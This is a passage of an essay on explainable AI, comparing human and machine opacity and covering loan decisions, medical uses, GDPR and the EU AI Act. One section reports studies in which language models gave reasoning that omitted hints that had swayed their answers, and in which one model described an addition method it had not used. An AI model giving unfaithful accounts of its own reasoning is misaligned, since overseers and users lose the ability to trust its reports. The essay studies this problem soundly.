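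Comparing AI systems with human decision-makers, who are also opaque, rebuts the view that people are transparent, which many seem to hold. According to The Psychologist, Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues believe that people object to opaque algorithms because they wrongly assume that they understand how other people decide. The comparison is a weaker reason to trust AI systems without explanations, because people who trust a judge or a surgeon without an explanation still have other evidence about them, and much of that evidence is missing or weaker for a machine.

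People trust each other partly because they are the same kind of creature. A passenger can roughly predict when a human driver will make mistakes, for example when he is tired or looking at his phone. For the same reason, an examiner can learn a good deal about how a teenager will drive next year from a test of less than an hour. Buijsman mentions that Tesla's cars have slowed down on the highway because the software mistook a full moon for an orange traffic light. An examiner would not think to test a teenager for that mistake. A record of good performance is therefore weaker evidence about a machine than about a person, unless the tests are much more varied.

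Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021) argue in *Algorithmic and human decision making* that the kind of explanation Zerilli and colleagues recommend, which refers to beliefs and desires, is useful for people but may not work for AI systems. Saying that a woman stayed at home because she wanted to save money helps others to predict what she will do next weekend. But a network that recognises dogs in photographs may depend on a complicated combination of the colours of particular pixels. Nobody can translate that combination into a belief about dogs, such as that they have four legs, and a made-up belief would not help anyone to predict which photographs the network will get wrong.

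Another difference is liability, since a careless surgeon can lose her licence or her savings and a program can't. Zerilli and colleagues answer that penalties exist because people have motives to behave badly and machines don't. That is true of the program, but the company that sells it may profit from software that flatters its users or rejects honest claims. The company can be made to pay only if someone can trace the harm to a choice it made. Buijsman warns that tracing the harm is hard when the person in charge blames the system and nobody can explain why the system went wrong.

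Zerilli and colleagues point out that a supreme court's rulings, like widely used software, affect millions of people, and that greater stakes call for more transparency from both. But software can repeat the same error everywhere it is used. If ten hospitals use the same program, its blind spot harms patients at all ten, and a second opinion from another of them will repeat the mistake, whereas a doctor's blind spot harms patients at one hospital, where a colleague may notice it.

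Even if people and machines were equally opaque, the demand for more openness would not necessarily be mistaken. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, rejects Zerilli and colleagues' argument and identifies the contrary assumption as one of its two premises. One could also remove the double standard by asking more of judges. Judges have a right to privacy and nobody can inspect their brains, but neither limit applies to software. Günther and Kasirzadeh therefore argue that people should make software as transparent as they can at a reasonable cost. They add that people are more responsible for what software does than for what other people do, because they choose how to design it.

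Their main example is a Boeing 737 Max that crashed and killed 189 people. A program meant to keep the aircraft stable relied on a single sensor. When that sensor failed and sent a false signal about the plane's angle, the program pushed the nose down. Saying that the program "believed" the plane was climbing is accurate but useless to the engineers, who need to know that the design depended on one sensor. The crash is a good reason to have engineers and regulators inspect a design before anyone flies in it, but not to explain the program to each passenger. The program also differed from systems that learn their own rules and that even their designers don't understand.

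People who trust one another without an explanation usually have something else to go on, such as a record or a reputation that the other person could lose, and they can ask questions if they become worried. When they trust a stranger only for his steady gaze, they are often wrong to do so, and a machine that copies the gaze gives them no better reason. Trust between people shows that an explanation is not the only possible ground for trust, but it does not follow that AI systems need no explanations. Someone still has to show that a particular system can be trusted on other grounds.

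### Whether faithful explanations are available

Some systems are easy to explain faithfully. American doctors estimate a patient's risk of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years from nine facts about her, including her age, cholesterol and blood pressure. Shah notes that the calculation involves only multiplication and addition, so anyone can see what raised her score. Buijsman cites several studies that found no clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability, though people often assume there is one. There is little reason to use an opaque system where a simple one performs as well.

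Developers usually explain a deep neural network by building a simpler model that imitates it and then explaining the simpler model. Suppose a bank uses a network to decide on 10,000 loan applications, and a simple rule based on income and debt gives the same result in 95% of them. If the bank uses the rule to explain its decisions, 500 applicants will receive an explanation for the opposite of the decision they got.

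Many of the other 9,500 explanations may also be wrong. The network might penalise applicants from certain districts, while the rule gives low income as the reason, because incomes in those districts tend to be low. An applicant who believes the rule may work longer hours to raise her income, apply again, and be turned down again because of where she lives. Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that nobody can check whether such an approximation is faithful to the network's internal features without knowing what those features mean. That goes a little too far, since the bank can change one figure on an application and see whether the network's decision changes. But this test shows only what the network would do with the changed application, not why.

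*Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* (2025) raises a more basic objection. Giving someone's reasons for a decision means saying what they believed and cared about, which assumes that they have recognisable beliefs and concerns. Opaque systems do not, so the methods for explaining them can at best report causes. People who mistake these causes for reasons may expect too much of the system and rely on it too heavily. For example, if a bank's software lists "time at current address" as a factor, a customer may think that someone considered whether people who move house are bad borrowers, when the software has only found a pattern in old records.

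Large language models can explain their answers in ordinary language, but evidence from 2025 suggests that these explanations often don't reflect how the models reached their answers. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave language models multiple-choice questions with added hints, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model mentioned the hint in the reasoning it wrote before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time, and R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did so 39% of the time.

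Another team at Anthropic traced the calculations inside a Claude model as it added 36 and 59. One set of calculations estimated the total while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding the units and carrying the one. It had presumably learned to explain sums from texts in which people explain them. Companies have since replaced all these models, and newer ones may report their reasoning more faithfully, but a reader can't tell from the text alone whether they do.

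Tracing of this kind might eventually produce faithful explanations. Buijsman considers it promising because researchers can find parts of a network that affect its behaviour and then change them. But the changes don't always have the intended effect, which suggests that researchers understand the parts better than the whole. A trace is also very hard for anyone but the researchers to follow, so it may be faithful without being understandable.

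Zerilli and colleagues emphasise that people do not always report their own reasoning accurately either. But a person's stated reason can still limit what they do later. If a manager says she turned down an employee's request for leave because it came too late, her staff can hold her to that rule when her friend applies late the next week, even if lateness was not her real reason. The reason a language model gives for one answer does not limit its next answer unless someone builds a system that checks one against the other.

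Some philosophers think faithfulness is the wrong goal. *Justifiability and AI* (2026) distinguishes explaining a decision, which requires giving the reasons that moved the decision-maker, from justifying it, which requires only giving reasons that make the decision right. Opaque systems can provide justifications but not explanations. The paper concludes that people can trust a model that is justifiable even if nobody can explain it.

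This is plausible when people can check the justification. If a program claims that a number is not prime and gives two factors, anyone can multiply them, however the program found them. It is less plausible for loans. A bank could justify each refusal by pointing to a short credit history, and nobody reading a single letter would find fault with it. But if the network overlooks short credit histories in men and not in women, the system is unfair even though every justification is sound. To discover this, someone has to compare many decisions or find out what the network actually responds to.

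So the third premise is true of simple systems, but mostly not yet true of the large networks people most want to apply it to. The fourth seems to hold mainly for explanations that make an answer easier to check, since most other explanations did not help people reject bad advice.

### Reasons owed to the people affected

Another argument for explanations does not depend on trust. A woman whose bank refuses her a loan seems entitled to know why, whether she is certain that its software is accurate or thinks that crooks run the bank.

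Kate Vredenburgh bases the case for explanations on a right to what she calls informed self-advocacy. People need to know the rules so they can plan, and how the rules were applied to them so they can object to mistakes. Bram Vaassen adds that people who can't find out what affects important decisions about them lose some of their ability to shape their own lives. Seth Lazar argues that anyone who uses AI to exercise power over others has to justify it to them, even if every decision is the best one possible. Buijsman, who discusses all three, thinks these are good reasons to want explanations whatever the results. For the same reasons, Shah, who sees little need for explanations in medicine, thinks the law should require them when software refuses someone a job, a loan or bail.

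The information the woman needs depends on why the bank turned her down. If her file contains a missed payment that belongs to someone else with the same name, she only has to see the data the bank used in order to correct the error. If the file is accurate but her income was £200 a year too low, the bank can find this out by rerunning the software with different incomes, without knowing how the software works.

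The hardest case is when the facts are correct but the reasoning is bad. Suppose that, like the borrower in Chan's experiment, she had spent two years studying instead of working, and the software held the gap against her. She can object only if she knows that the gap counted against her and how. Buijsman thinks there is no good substitute for an explanation here, because people can't argue against reasoning they haven't heard.

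Telling her what she would have to change has drawbacks too. If she spends a year raising her income by £200, the bank may have retrained the software and changed the threshold by then. Any of several changes might also have got her the loan, and the bank can choose which to mention. It might tell her to earn more when closing an old credit card would have been enough.

Some researchers, including Buijsman in earlier work, have proposed that organisations publish information about an AI system as a whole, such as its purpose, error rates and known biases. This could help a campaign group show that a bank should not be using its software. It would do little for a woman whom a generally fair system has treated unfairly, because she couldn't tell from figures about a million decisions what happened in hers.

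Buijsman's own solution is to keep opaque systems away from decisions that people may want to contest. In the first of his three examples, a system for patients who may have sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, suggests possible diagnoses and further tests but does not say whether the patient has sepsis. The doctor makes the diagnosis from the test results and can explain it without mentioning the system. In the second, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, one radiologist and an AI system independently examined each woman's scan, in place of the usual two radiologists. If either flagged possible cancer, the woman had further tests. This saved a lot of work and detected more cancers. In the third, software at a health insurer automatically pays claims that it scores highly enough. An employee considers all the others without help from the software, so a person has decided every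 rejection and can explain it.

These arrangements show that an opaque system can be useful in serious matters without leaving anyone unable to object, but the system still has some influence on the outcome. If the insurer's software gives low scores to claims from immigrants, more of their claims will go to an employee who might refuse them, and those claimants will all wait longer for any payment. The employee will give reasons for each refusal but can't explain why the software referred so many of these claims. Similarly, a doctor can explain a diagnosis from the tests she ordered, but not why the system failed to suggest the test that would have changed it. The insurer can partly address this by comparing how often the software refers claims from different groups, which requires records of its decisions but not an explanation of how it makes them.

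The reasons the employee gives may not be his real ones either. He knows that he sees only the claims the software did not approve, which may make him suspicious before he reads them. Still, he has to give reasons that the customer can dispute, and she can challenge a weak one on appeal.

### What the law asks for

The laws that require explanations differ in who must explain and to whom.

| Law | Who explains to whom | What they have to explain |
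|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 15 | An organisation, to the person whose data it uses | The logic involved in certain fully automated decisions |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | The maker of a high-risk system, to the organisation that uses it | How to interpret the system's output and use it properly |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation that uses the system, to the person affected | The system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision |
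| US credit law | A lender, to an applicant it turns down | The specific main reasons for the refusal |

Article 22 of the GDPR, which took effect in May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to certain fully automated decisions, and requires safeguards where such decisions are allowed. Zerilli and colleagues noted at the time that the GDPR mentioned explaining individual decisions only in Recital 71, a non-binding introductory passage. Article 15 is binding, but it gives people a right only to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and lawyers disagreed for years about how much that covered.

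In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because the agency's software had rated her a poor risk. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data. A copy of the algorithm would not be enough, because she could not be expected to understand it, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be. If the agency claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which decides what she may see. The court linked her right to an explanation with her right to contest the decision.

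American lenders have had to give reasons for denying credit since the 1970s, long before neural networks became a concern. Under the rules that implement the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender can't just say that an applicant's score was too low. It must name the factors it actually used, but it doesn't have to explain how or why they counted against her. A lender may therefore cite "length of residence" without telling her whether she had moved too recently.

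The AI Act's Article 13 comes closest to the argument from trust, since it is meant to help the organisations that buy a system use it well. It requires less than the House of Lords committee asked for, because a maker can meet much of it with instructions that describe the system's accuracy and limits. It also isn't in force yet, because an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the main duties on high-risk systems, including Article 13, until December 2027, and until August 2028 for some systems.

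The other duties exist mainly so that people can challenge decisions or find out whether someone has treated them unfairly, which affects what counts as an adequate explanation. Both the European court and the American rules require an explanation to give the factors that the decision actually depended on. A lender that can offer only a good justification, which an unexplainable model might well supply, has not complied.
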